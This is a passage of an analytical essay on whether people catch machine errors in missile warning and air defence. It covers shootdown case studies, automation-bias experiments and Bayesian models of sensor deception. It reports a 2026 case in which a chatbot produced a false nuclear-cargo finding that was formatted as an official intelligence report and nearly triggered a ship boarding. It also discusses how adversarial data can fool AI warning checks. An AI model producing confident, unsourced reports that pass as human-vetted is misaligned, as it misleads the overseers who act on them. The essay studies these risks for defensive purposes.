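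### How much of the record is missing?

The famous alarms are a small fraction of the doubtful signals. Hart and Goldwater count 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American duty officers conferred about a detection that might threaten North America. Over the same period, officials called four threat assessment conferences, in October 1979, November 1979, March 1980 and on 3 June 1980. They called the March conference after Soviet forces fired four missiles in a training exercise and the possible path of one of them covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, 1980, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*). The next level of conference, which would have included the president, had never been called.

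These counts leave out errors by computers and communications equipment, because NORAD did not record them before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year. Podvig describes documentary evidence on Soviet accidents as virtually nonexistent, although he is fairly confident that researchers know of the most serious ones.

The number of serious cases is too small to establish how reliable correction is. Suppose that each alarm had the same chance q of going uncorrected, independently of the others. The probability that people would catch all five of the alarms in military warning systems is

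(1 − q)⁵.

Even if q were 30 per cent, this would be 0.17, or about one in six. The known cases are also a biased sample, because a failure that led to a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it. And q could be much higher for a deception by someone who had read about these cases than for an accident.

A less famous Soviet false alarm was cancelled only about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official and did not tell his superiors. Warning of the simulated attack from China reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's, and the army command centre cancelled the alarm. According to Podvig, nobody had started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. On Blair's schedule for an American launch, a correction that late would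 come at about the time the first American missiles left.

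## Do people correct a mistaken machine when they have the chance?

People caught every known nuclear false alarm in time, so we can learn little from those cases about how correction fails. Air-defence crews, however, have fired on misidentified aircraft, and investigators have reconstructed some of these cases almost second by second. In most of the reconstructed cases, somebody could have stopped the shot. Lack of time was only part of the reason nobody did, and in the most thoroughly documented case people made the mistake even though the machine was right.

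### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system.

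| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Radar detects the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 40 | An operator reports an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53:45 | 15 | Altitude reports to the captain are still correct |
| Seconds later | 12–15 | A petty officer reports that the aircraft is descending |
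| 06:54:05 | About 10 | The captain orders the crew to fire |

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of the possible threat for about four of those minutes, but he was occupied with the gunboats for most of that time. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

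The F-14 report came from the equipment that tells friend from foe. It sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but the operator briefly received a military one that Iranian F-14s used. He had pointed the equipment at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner unless he adjusted it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried the signal of a military aircraft on the ground. The error was partly a design fault, because an operator could believe he was querying one aircraft while receiving a reply from another.

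The airliner climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit it, but the petty officer kept reporting that it was descending, and was shouting by the end. Nothing in the equipment explains the mistake, since his console and the one in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser both showed the airliner climbing. The adviser passed the report on without looking at his console. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told investigators. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening misperceives whatever doesn't fit.

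Between 20 and 30 seconds passed from the first report of a descent to the decision to fire. Reading a number off a console takes a few seconds, so there was time for this check. Under the correction test, the failure was in noticing, because nobody suspected an error and so nobody looked for one.

Other evidence pointed to an airliner. One officer on the Vincennes suggested the aircraft was commercial. It was inside a civilian air corridor, though three or four miles from the centre line and 27 minutes late. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged it harmless only seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

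Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought most of this evidence could not have settled the matter, because an attacker might send a civilian code or fly in an air corridor to hide his identity. Each point is reasonable by itself. But a crew that expects deception can explain away even true evidence, so the airliner could have done little to prove its innocence except answer the radio or turn away.

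Crowe and Crist both defended Captain Rogers's decision to fire, given what his officers had told him, but they disagreed about the altitude report. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, while Crist wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems slightly more persuasive. Rogers had already refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no military radar from the aircraft, and the reported descent towards the ship gave him a new reason to fire. But the aircraft was also ten miles closer by then, and nobody can tell how much each factor influenced him.

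### Patriot and flight 752

Both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began with a machine error. A British board of inquiry reported on one of them in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's descent matched the software's criteria, which were broad because they were meant to cover such missiles from anywhere in the world. The Patriot crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no answer, probably because it had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

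The crew had little information with which to check the symbol on their screen, because their communications equipment had not arrived and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. Their training had focused on recognising threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, so it might have corrected the mistake before the crew did.

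Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. A 2005 review of the system's record by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That might have suited a mass missile attack. But in Iraq, allied aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties and the enemy fired only a handful of ballistic missiles, so almost everything in the sky was friendly.

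On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American forces in Iraq hours earlier, and its units were expecting retaliation. According to Iran's accident investigators, the missile crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it with north, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was leaving Tehran's airport but therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west.

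An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The investigators reported that he tried to contact his coordination centre, that the message did not get through, and that the rules required him to hold fire if he got no reply. On this account, the human-in-the-loop safeguard would have worked if he had obeyed it. However, Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, complained that the investigators offered little evidence for their explanation.

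### Friendly fire since 2024

Many of the same errors recurred on 21 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first destroyed an F/A-18, whose crew ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the navy's 152-page investigation.

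The ship's friend-or-foe equipment and its data link with the aircraft had been failing for weeks, and that night the link was down for about three hours. Even so, investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Some of the crew also thought all friendly aircraft had landed. The system labelled the two fighters "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi missiles.

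The strike group's lawyer was the first on the staff to see that something was wrong, when he noticed that one supposed missile now had the blue marking of a friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. An order could not have saved the first aircraft, but the crew had also targeted a third fighter, which they did not fire at. People noticed the error within about a minute, and the delay was in sending the stop order, as it was in Hawaii.

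The investigation was harsher than the one in 1988. It judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to The Washington Times (2025).

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, and all six crew members survived, according to a US Central Command statement in Reuters' *Kuwait mistakenly shoots down three US fighter planes* (2026). The statement attributed the shootdowns to Kuwaiti "air defenses", which suggests a ground battery. But Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur*, a Romanian report relaying the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, says a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired all three missiles. The same sources said that Kuwait's forces were on their highest alert after drone attacks and declared the jets hostile when the jets appeared on radar. The public accounts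 do not establish whether software or a person made that identification.

### The Chinese ship

A few weeks or months later, during the same war, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises an account in which an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly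 before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. A chatbot's answer invites some suspicion, but an official report normally means that a trained person has weighed the sources. This report looked official although no trained person had done that, and readers further up the chain could not tell from the page. Officials told CNN that the American government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before people act on it.

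This account comes from one news organisation, CNN, which cited four anonymous people familiar with the incident. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the boarding preparations to two of them. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and Central Command did not immediately respond to a separate inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious provocation, but whether it led to war would have depended partly on how China chose to respond.

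Accounts also differ on how officials found the mistake. The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that CNN's report does not explain how it was found. This matters because officials could rely on a routine review to catch the next such error, but could not rely on someone happening to ask the right question.

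Keating considers the case close to a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. That is plausible, but nobody has said what contrary evidence the analyst had or whether the analyst looked for any. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former air force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that even before AI, bad intelligence officers never questioned where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

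People can run short of time to correct a machine when it handles many targets, as well as when it acts quickly. Keating cites a Bloomberg report that the United States hit 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, with the help of Maven, an AI command system. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, although many people work in parallel and prepare some targets well in advance. One of the strikes hit a school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. The cause was probably outdated data, which someone might have noticed if they had checked that target individually.

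### What experiments have measured

Accidents are poor evidence of how often people correct machines, because investigators rarely study cases where a crew ignored a bad recommendation. In experiments, researchers can count both the bad recommendations people reject and the ones they follow.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment with a military theme, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and asked them to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants gave a first answer, received advice that supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

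People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the adviser was described. If the pattern holds among soldiers, a short course on AI might make some operators worse at catching its errors. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake.

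In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants aerial images and asked them to decide whether each target was an enemy or an ally and whether to fire a missile. A robot or a computer program then agreed or disagreed with them. Its advice was random, but when it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases.

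A simple calculation shows what this does to a human check. Suppose a person is right with probability a, the machine's advice is random and so disagrees half the time, and the person gives way in a share r of the disagreements. The final chance of being right is

a − r(a − ½).

Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time without the machine, but gives way to it two-thirds of the time, ends up right about 57 per cent of the time.

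Experts do not always correct a mistaken machine. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors who had been trained in AI diagnosed written cases with advice from a chatbot. One group, whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases, scored about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the group whose advice contained none. The sample was small, and the result may not carry over to air defence. Still, the doctors had relevant knowledge, had been warned that such tools make mistakes, and were not under threat of attack.

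These experiments support the claim that people often defer to a mistaken machine. They do not show how often this would happen in a missile-warning centre, where staff work in teams, follow rehearsed checks and can consult other sensors.

### A president in virtual reality

One experiment does imitate a nuclear warning. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt, a physicist, built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card with the president's codes. The participant plays the president. Officials report that missiles are heading for the United States and explain the ways to retaliate, and the participant has about 15 minutes to decide. That is more time than Blair's timetable allows, although the 15 minutes include the briefing.

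According to early press accounts, most participants chose to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If those accounts are right, the procedure may push people towards a launch, as Blair feared. When officials spend their time describing strikes, a strike looks like the expected answer, and a participant who wants to wait has to argue against the direction of the discussion.

The simulation is weaker evidence on whether a president would discover a false warning. If the scenario gives participants no way to find an error, retaliating doesn't count as failing to correct one. Participants may also reasonably assume that the missiles are real within the story. A sharper test would use two versions of the scenario, identical except that one contains a clue that the warning is false, and compare how often people launch in each.

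### When operators distrust a true warning

The crew of the Vincennes was too ready to see a threat, partly because the crew of another ship had missed a real one fourteen months earlier. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft approached the frigate USS Stark in the same waters. The Stark's crew tracked the aircraft but did not treat it as a threat, and the aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors. Afterwards American commanders received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them.

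Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave people an imperfect alarm while they did another task. Frequent false alarms harmed performance more than frequent missed events did. False alarms made people less willing to act on a warning and also made them trust the alarm less when it was silent.

Frequent false alarms do not always weaken people's response to real ones. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 collision alerts at American air-traffic control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond more slowly or less often to the real ones. They could watch the aircraft on their own screens and had often begun to act before the alert. People who can easily check an alarm have less need to decide in advance whether to believe it.

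Some distrust is also rational. Suppose that a nuclear attack happens once in 1,000 years and that a warning system gives two false alarms a year. Over that period there would be 2,000 false alarms and one real one, so before anyone checks it, an alarm has about a 0.05 per cent chance of being real. If engineers cut the false alarms to one every 20 years, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, roughly 40 times as high. Operators would be right to take the better system's alarms more seriously, though their trust would also help anyone trying to fool them.

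This makes the record of nuclear false alarms harder to interpret. Officers rejected every one of them, but an officer who rejected all alarms without looking would have done just as well. Because the record contains no real attack, it cannot be used to estimate how many true warnings people would have dismissed. The documents do describe officers checking their sensors, which is some evidence that they were not rejecting alarms merely out of habit.

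### What makes correction more likely

More time helps only if somebody uses it to check. The crew of the Vincennes had the few seconds needed to read an altitude, and the officials who read the report on the Chinese ship had enough time to get aircraft into the air. Those officials seem to have checked because a dangerous and visible action was approaching. Facing a launch order might also prompt a president to check, but by then almost no time would be left.

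Evidence against a mistake has to be independent, and it has to reach the person who decides. Three other members of the Vincennes's crew supported the petty officer's belief that the airliner was descending, but investigators could not tell whether they had reached it separately. If four people each have a 10 per cent chance of misreading a display, and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is

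0.1⁴ = 0.0001.

If three of them are repeating the first, it is still 0.1. The two situations would have sounded the same to the captain. His large screens could not display altitude live, so he depended on what people told him. Crowe recommended that the navy find a way to show on those screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm any report that changed the assessment just as the captain was about to fire.

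Someone with enough authority must also voice the doubt. Petrov had that authority because his job was to judge the warning. Rogers had the authority to refuse his adviser, and did so once. The officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial did not have that authority, and nobody followed up the suggestion. Penalties can affect how readily people question a warning. Crist formally censured the air-warfare adviser for failing to verify what he told his captain, but Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the defence secretary agreed. The vice admiral who signed off the investigation into the Gettysburg's strike group wrote that a proper assessment of the accumulated risks would have inspired "a questioning attitude".

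A president would have several times as long to decide as most of these crews had, and the warning would come from better sensors. It is less certain that advisers would be free to question the warning, because in Blair's account they speak on the emergency call only when asked.

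## How far do independent sensors and AI checks protect against deception?

Members of a crew can repeat one another's mistakes, as they may have done on the Vincennes. Dual phenomenology guards against the same problem among sensors by checking one type against another. A fault in an infrared satellite should not affect a radar, so an attack that both detect is probably real. Developers hope that AI can provide a further check. Both safeguards work much better against accidents than against an adversary, who can look for a deception that gets past all the checks.

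### Choosing the alarm threshold

A sensor raises an alarm when the evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real attacks but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a satellite's software scores the scene once an hour on how closely it resembles a missile launch. Ordinary background scores 0 on average and a real launch about 6, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With an alarm threshold of 3.7, the software detects 99 per cent of launches and gives a false alarm about once in 13 months. To detect 99.9 per cent, engineers would have to lower the threshold to 3, and false alarms would come about every 31 days.

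Waiting for more data improves the evidence but uses up time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) develops a mathematical model to help intelligence analysts time a warning by weighing the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one, given the lead time that response plans assume. The launch policy is also a kind of threshold. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) compares four policies, including waiting for the first impact, and makes the choice depend partly on how reliable the warning is.

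The effect of adding a second sensor depends on how the two are combined. If an alarm requires both sensors, false alarms become very rare, but the share of missed attacks roughly doubles, from 1 to 2 per cent, and an attacker can hide by defeating only one sensor. If either sensor can trigger the alarm, an attack is harder to hide but easier to fake. Dual phenomenology requires both sensors to indicate an attack before a launch, so it protects against a faked attack but adds some exposure to masking.

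### Two alarms on an ordinary day

The following example uses invented figures. In any given hour:

- a real attack begins with a probability of 1 in 10 million, or about once in 1,100 years;
- each sensor detects a real attack with a probability of 0.99;
- each sensor raises a false alarm with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

chance of attack = pD ÷ [pD + (1 − p)F].

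Here p is the probability, before any alarm, of an attack; D is the probability of getting these alarms if there is an attack; and F is the probability of getting them if there is none.

After one alarm, with D at 0.99 and F at 0.0001, the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. The alarm makes an attack almost 10,000 times as likely as before, but false alarms are still about 1,000 times as common as attacks. If a second, independent sensor also raises an alarm, F falls to 0.0001², or 1 in 100 million, and the chance of an attack rises to about 91 per cent.

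Now suppose there is also a 1 in a million chance each hour of a deception that fools both sensors. If both then raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 9 per cent. The chance is this low because deception is now ten times as likely as a real attack to set off both sensors, even though neither has become less reliable.

Adding more sensors would not solve this. With enough of them, the chance that all would err by coincidence becomes negligible. But if the same deception fools every one, the chance of a real attack cannot rise above

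p ÷ (p + s),

where s is the probability of the deception. In this example the limit is 9 per cent. For two alarms to mean that an attack is more likely than not, successful deceptions would have to be rarer than attacks.

### The same alarms in a crisis

Suppose that in a crisis the probability of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 each hour. At that rate, an attack within a month would be more likely than not. One alarm would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack, the same as two alarms on the ordinary day.

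If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deception that fools both sensors, the probability of a real attack after two alarms is only about 50 per cent. With deception that likely, the probability would already be 47 per cent after one alarm, so the second sensor adds almost nothing.

| Evidence | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, nothing known from the other sensor | 0.1% | 91% |
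| One alarm, and the other sensor detects nothing | 0.001% | 9% |
| Two alarms, no deception possible | 91% | 99.999% |
| Two alarms, joint deception possible | 9% | 50% |

A sensor's failure to detect an attack is strong evidence against one only if the sensor has had a chance to detect it. Radar confirmation comes late, so a satellite alarm in the first ten minutes of a crisis belongs in the top row of the table.

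Nobody knows whether deception is ever as likely as attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that even ordinary probabilities in this field may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them. There is even less evidence for estimating the probability of deception. A state would usually have little reason to fake an attack by its own missiles, since it would suffer the retaliation, so a third party seems a more plausible culprit.

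A third party might be able to deceive officials without tampering with the sensors. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, point out that outsiders could raise tensions between the United States and Russia and make either country more likely to misread events. If someone convinced American officials that they were in the crisis described above when the real danger had not changed, the officials would read an ordinary false alarm as a 91 per cent chance of attack. The true chance would still be 0.1 per cent.

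### How two sensors come to share an error

According to *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), a set of notes on nuclear command, the physicist and later US defence secretary Ashton Carter thought in 1987 that redundant sensors were very unlikely to give false reports at the same time. But he thought a failure common to them might defeat the system.

A small overlap is enough. If 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms on the ordinary day have a cause that affects both sensors, the probability of a joint false alarm is

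0.01 × 0.0001 = 1 in a million.

That equals the probability of the deception, so the chance after two alarms is again only about 9 per cent, this time without an adversary.

Engineers can't establish that sensors fail independently just by watching the system run. After n hours without a particular error, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its hourly probability is below about 3/n. To show that two sensors err together less than once in 100 million hours, they would need 300 million hours of records without a joint error, or about 34,000 years. They therefore have to argue from the system's design that the sensors are independent.

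The simplest common cause of false alarms across independent sensors is a real rocket. An infrared satellite watching Norway in January 1995 could have detected the research rocket's booster and correctly confirmed the launch that Russian radar had detected. Using sensors based on different physical principles helps to establish that something has been launched, but not why.

Satellites and radars are also not fully independent, because their data later pass through the same networks, software and displays. The false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 arose at this stage, and officers identified them as false by checking the sensors. Hays warns that moving from analogue to digital equipment brings cyber and supply-chain problems that the old systems lacked or had in a different form. If the satellite and radar systems both used the same vulnerable component, an intruder might need only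 one flaw to compromise both.

The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed rates infrared and radar coverage separately. Each earns a green rating if it includes at least 75 per cent of the area from which a threat might come, so even two green ratings do not guarantee that both kinds of sensor cover the whole area.

For regional warning, a green rating requires two infrared satellites to view the whole area from different angles. This can expose a false signal that depends on the viewing angle, such as a glint of sunlight. Two views give less protection against a false heat source on the ground, which would look hot to both satellites. The instruction also warns of a "double release", when one station reports a single missile under two track numbers. The station must cancel one of the reports immediately, because users might otherwise count one observation as two.

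Intelligence may also serve as a second sensor. In the *Appendix and Supplement* to their model, Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence. Reports of a crisis plus one false alarm could therefore have justified high confidence. This rule is looser than the one Wright and Fetter describe, but it makes sense against accidents, since a crisis and one alarm produced 91 per cent in the example. However, an adversary may find it easier to plant a false intelligence report than to create a false radar track.

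### Models built on real alarm rates

Barrett and colleagues use records in place of some of the guesswork. In their model, a detection by one sensor system prompts a "missile display conference" of duty officers. If a second system corroborates it, officers call the threat assessment conference described earlier. If NORAD then has high confidence, it calls a "missile attack conference" with the president.

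The United States held 999 display conferences between 1977 and 1983, with annual totals ranging from 43 to 255. Over the same period it held six threat assessment conferences, two in each of three years. Staff therefore resolved more than 99 per cent of the alarms at the lowest level, which is good evidence that checking works against everyday noise.

The record provides weaker evidence about two sensors being wrong at the same time. Four of the threat assessment conferences, the ones from 1979 and 1980 described earlier, followed a falling rocket body detected by one radar, test data, a real Soviet missile exercise and a failed chip. None began because two kinds of sensor had made independent mistakes at once. A calculation based on such coincidences would miss the ways these alarms reached the higher level.

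The model assumes that both countries would need evidence from satellites and radars to launch in calm times, but from only one of them in a crisis. An alarm from one sensor then becomes dangerous if staff cannot resolve it before the time to decide runs out. The chance of that is

e^(−w/y),

where w is the time available and y is the average time staff take to resolve an alarm.

With invented values of 12 minutes for w and 3 for y, the chance that an alarm remains unresolved is 1.8 per cent. At 149 display conferences a year, the median of the seven real figures, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12 alarms, and the chance that at least one would remain unresolved is about 20 per cent. If a deceiver doubled the average time to resolve an alarm to 6 minutes, that chance would rise to about 80 per cent. Making alarms slower to check can therefore help an adversary as much as causing more of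 them.

An earlier model by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Sennott (1986) implied that, under launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. That figure does not measure how often such crises occur.

Barrett and colleagues included the chance of a crisis, taking one in 50 years as the most likely rate. Their median estimate of the annual probability that either country would launch on a false warning is 0.9 per cent, with a mean of 2 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a false warning in calm times, the median falls to 0.3 per cent.

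These estimates depend heavily on how the model treats things that have never happened. Nobody has launched on a false warning, but that does not prove the probability is zero. For an event that has not occurred in n opportunities, Barrett and colleagues use a distribution with an average of

1 ÷ (n + 2).

This average is quite high when there have been few opportunities. Halving the number of false alarms therefore does not halve the estimated risk, because fewer alarms also mean fewer occasions on which people have shown they can handle them. Barrett and colleagues advise giving the exact results less weight than the ranges and trends.

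They also assume that Russian procedures work much like American ones, but Podvig describes a Soviet system that normally waited for explosions. If he is right, the model probably overstates the Russian part of the risk. But it also leaves out many ways a system could fail.

The model's main limitation for assessing deception is that it treats false alarms as independent events that arrive at random, whereas an adversary could choose the worst hour and produce several at once. The only deliberate cause in the model is a terrorist nuclear attack that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. This cause produces a median of 0.0006 false warnings a year at the highest level, compared with 0.01 from ordinary causes. The model includes no rate for spoofed sensors or altered data, and no public records exist from which to estimate one.

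In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a later RAND Corporation study, Anthony Barrett found that the level of US-Russian tension mattered in every false-alarm scenario he considered. Tension also mattered in the invented example, where the crisis changed the meaning of one alarm more than a second sensor did.

### What AI checks could add

AI could make each sensor's alarms more trustworthy. According to Agahi, software could discard false missile tracks, compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for unusual readings that suggest a faulty sensor. A program that checked for unusual readings in the message equipment as well as the sensors might have detected the failing chip of June 1980 from the sudden jumps it caused. Shaw and colleagues also identified improved confidence in warnings as one of the three main opportunities from their interviews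 with experts.

Suppose that AI removes nine out of ten false alarms from each sensor on an ordinary day, but also wrongly discards 1 per cent of real detections. Without deception, the chance that two alarms mean an attack rises from 91 to 99.9 per cent. But if the deception also fools the software, the chance with deception stays at about 9 per cent, because the AI has removed errors that were already unlikely to occur in both sensors at once.

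The software would have to catch deceptions to change that figure. If it caught nine out of ten, two alarms would imply about 49 per cent. That catch rate may be realistic against crude deceptions. Software could compare every track with every other almost instantly, and would probably detect identical heat tracks long before a busy analyst did. It could also test whether a missile's brightness, acceleration and later radar path all fit the same type of booster, so a deceiver would have to fake many more details correctly.

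An intruder with access to the network might know which details the software compares and could make them agree. The check is therefore most valuable when it uses data that arrive by a separate route.

### Scarce attacks and misleading confidence

Developers have as few real attacks for testing the software as for training it, so they would have to use simulations to learn how it behaves when dozens of missiles are launched at once. Comparing launches with known signatures is similarly limited, because it works best on familiar rockets. A new missile may match nothing in the library, and an ordinary space rocket carrying a weapon may match something harmless.

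Horowitz and colleagues write that older software that follows rules written by experts can be very reliable in predictable settings, but often performs poorly in situations its designers did not foresee. A nuclear attack would be such a situation for almost any system.

The lack of real attacks also makes a confidence score hard to interpret. A score is well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the signals scored at 90 per cent turn out to be real missiles. Software that is well calibrated in testing can be badly wrong in service, where real missiles make up a much smaller share of the signals.

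Suppose half the examples in a test are missiles, and the software correctly attaches 99 per cent confidence to one group of signals. In that group, missiles outnumber other things by 99 to 1. In service, only one in 10,000 of the signals that the software examines comes from a missile. The same evidence now implies

99 × (1 ÷ 9,999) ≈ 0.01,

or a chance of about 1 per cent. Engineers can correct the score if they know how common missiles are among the signals, but for a surprise attack they would have to guess. An operator who sees "99 per cent" on a screen has no way to tell whether anyone has made the correction.

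Deception can make an AI system's confidence useless as a guide to its accuracy. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that adversarial data could make neural networks misidentify things with high confidence, and that training on such data helped but did not solve the problem. In the infrared experiment by Hu and colleagues, retraining made the attack less successful but did not stop it, which suggests that the problem remained in 2026.

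### When a single score hides a disagreement

Fusion software combines data from several sensors into one picture, which saves operators from comparing screens. If it also reduces the data to one score, it can hide disagreement between the sensors, which is the best clue operators have that something is wrong. A score of 50 per cent might mean that a satellite and a radar both have weak evidence of an attack, or that the satellite has strong evidence and the radar, with a clear view, has detected nothing. In the second case, somebody should immediately check the satellite data for a fault or deception.

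Passing satellite and radar data through one AI model could also make the two sources less independent, because an input that exploits a weakness in the model might make it misread both. Using two models would help less if developers had trained them on the same simulated attacks, since an input that fooled one might fool the other.

People can leave disagreements out of summaries too. Under the STRATCOM instruction, staff who verify regional missile warnings give users a "worst case" scenario and point out any information they know is false. That is sensible for troops who need to take cover, but a false track would stay in the summary until someone recognised it as false. The instruction also mentions "walkers", who Hayes believes are staff who move between consoles to collect information and clear up discrepancies.

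AI could help people resolve conflicts between sensors by pointing them out, but it could also hide those conflicts. One expert whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared that a language model could instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that a president would assume subordinates had already weighed the information in it. If the radar had found nothing, the president would need to see that before reading the options for retaliation.

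## Does a warning system that can be fooled make a first strike more tempting?

In the crisis example, a single alarm meant a 91 per cent chance of attack. Whether that would make a leader fire depends on how much worse it would be to wait. If a country could absorb an attack and still hit back, its leader could hold fire despite a convincing alarm. If waiting might cost the country its ability to respond, a much weaker alarm could be enough to make its leader fire.

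### The burglar downstairs

The American economist Thomas Schelling analysed the temptation to strike first in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot out of fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

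In Schelling's first model, the two sides' fears of surprise attack do not feed on each other until somebody fires. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also had a known chance of attacking through irrationality or error. If that chance is 20 per cent on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back. If one side's chance rises above 50 per cent, the other does better by attacking, and both attack. If neither side's chance is that high, fears about the other side's fears do not make anyone choose to attack.

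Once Schelling adds a fallible warning system to his analysis, the risk of attack spirals. A state that comes to think an attack is more likely will sensibly require less evidence before it fires, which makes it more likely to fire by mistake. Its rival then faces a greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence for the same reason. Schelling calls such a system the "rational, mechanical counterpart" of nervousness.

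A simplified version of his equations gives an idea of the effect. Let b be each side's chance of attacking by mistake if it ignored the other's behaviour, and let k measure how strongly it reacts to the danger from the other side. The total chance B then settles where

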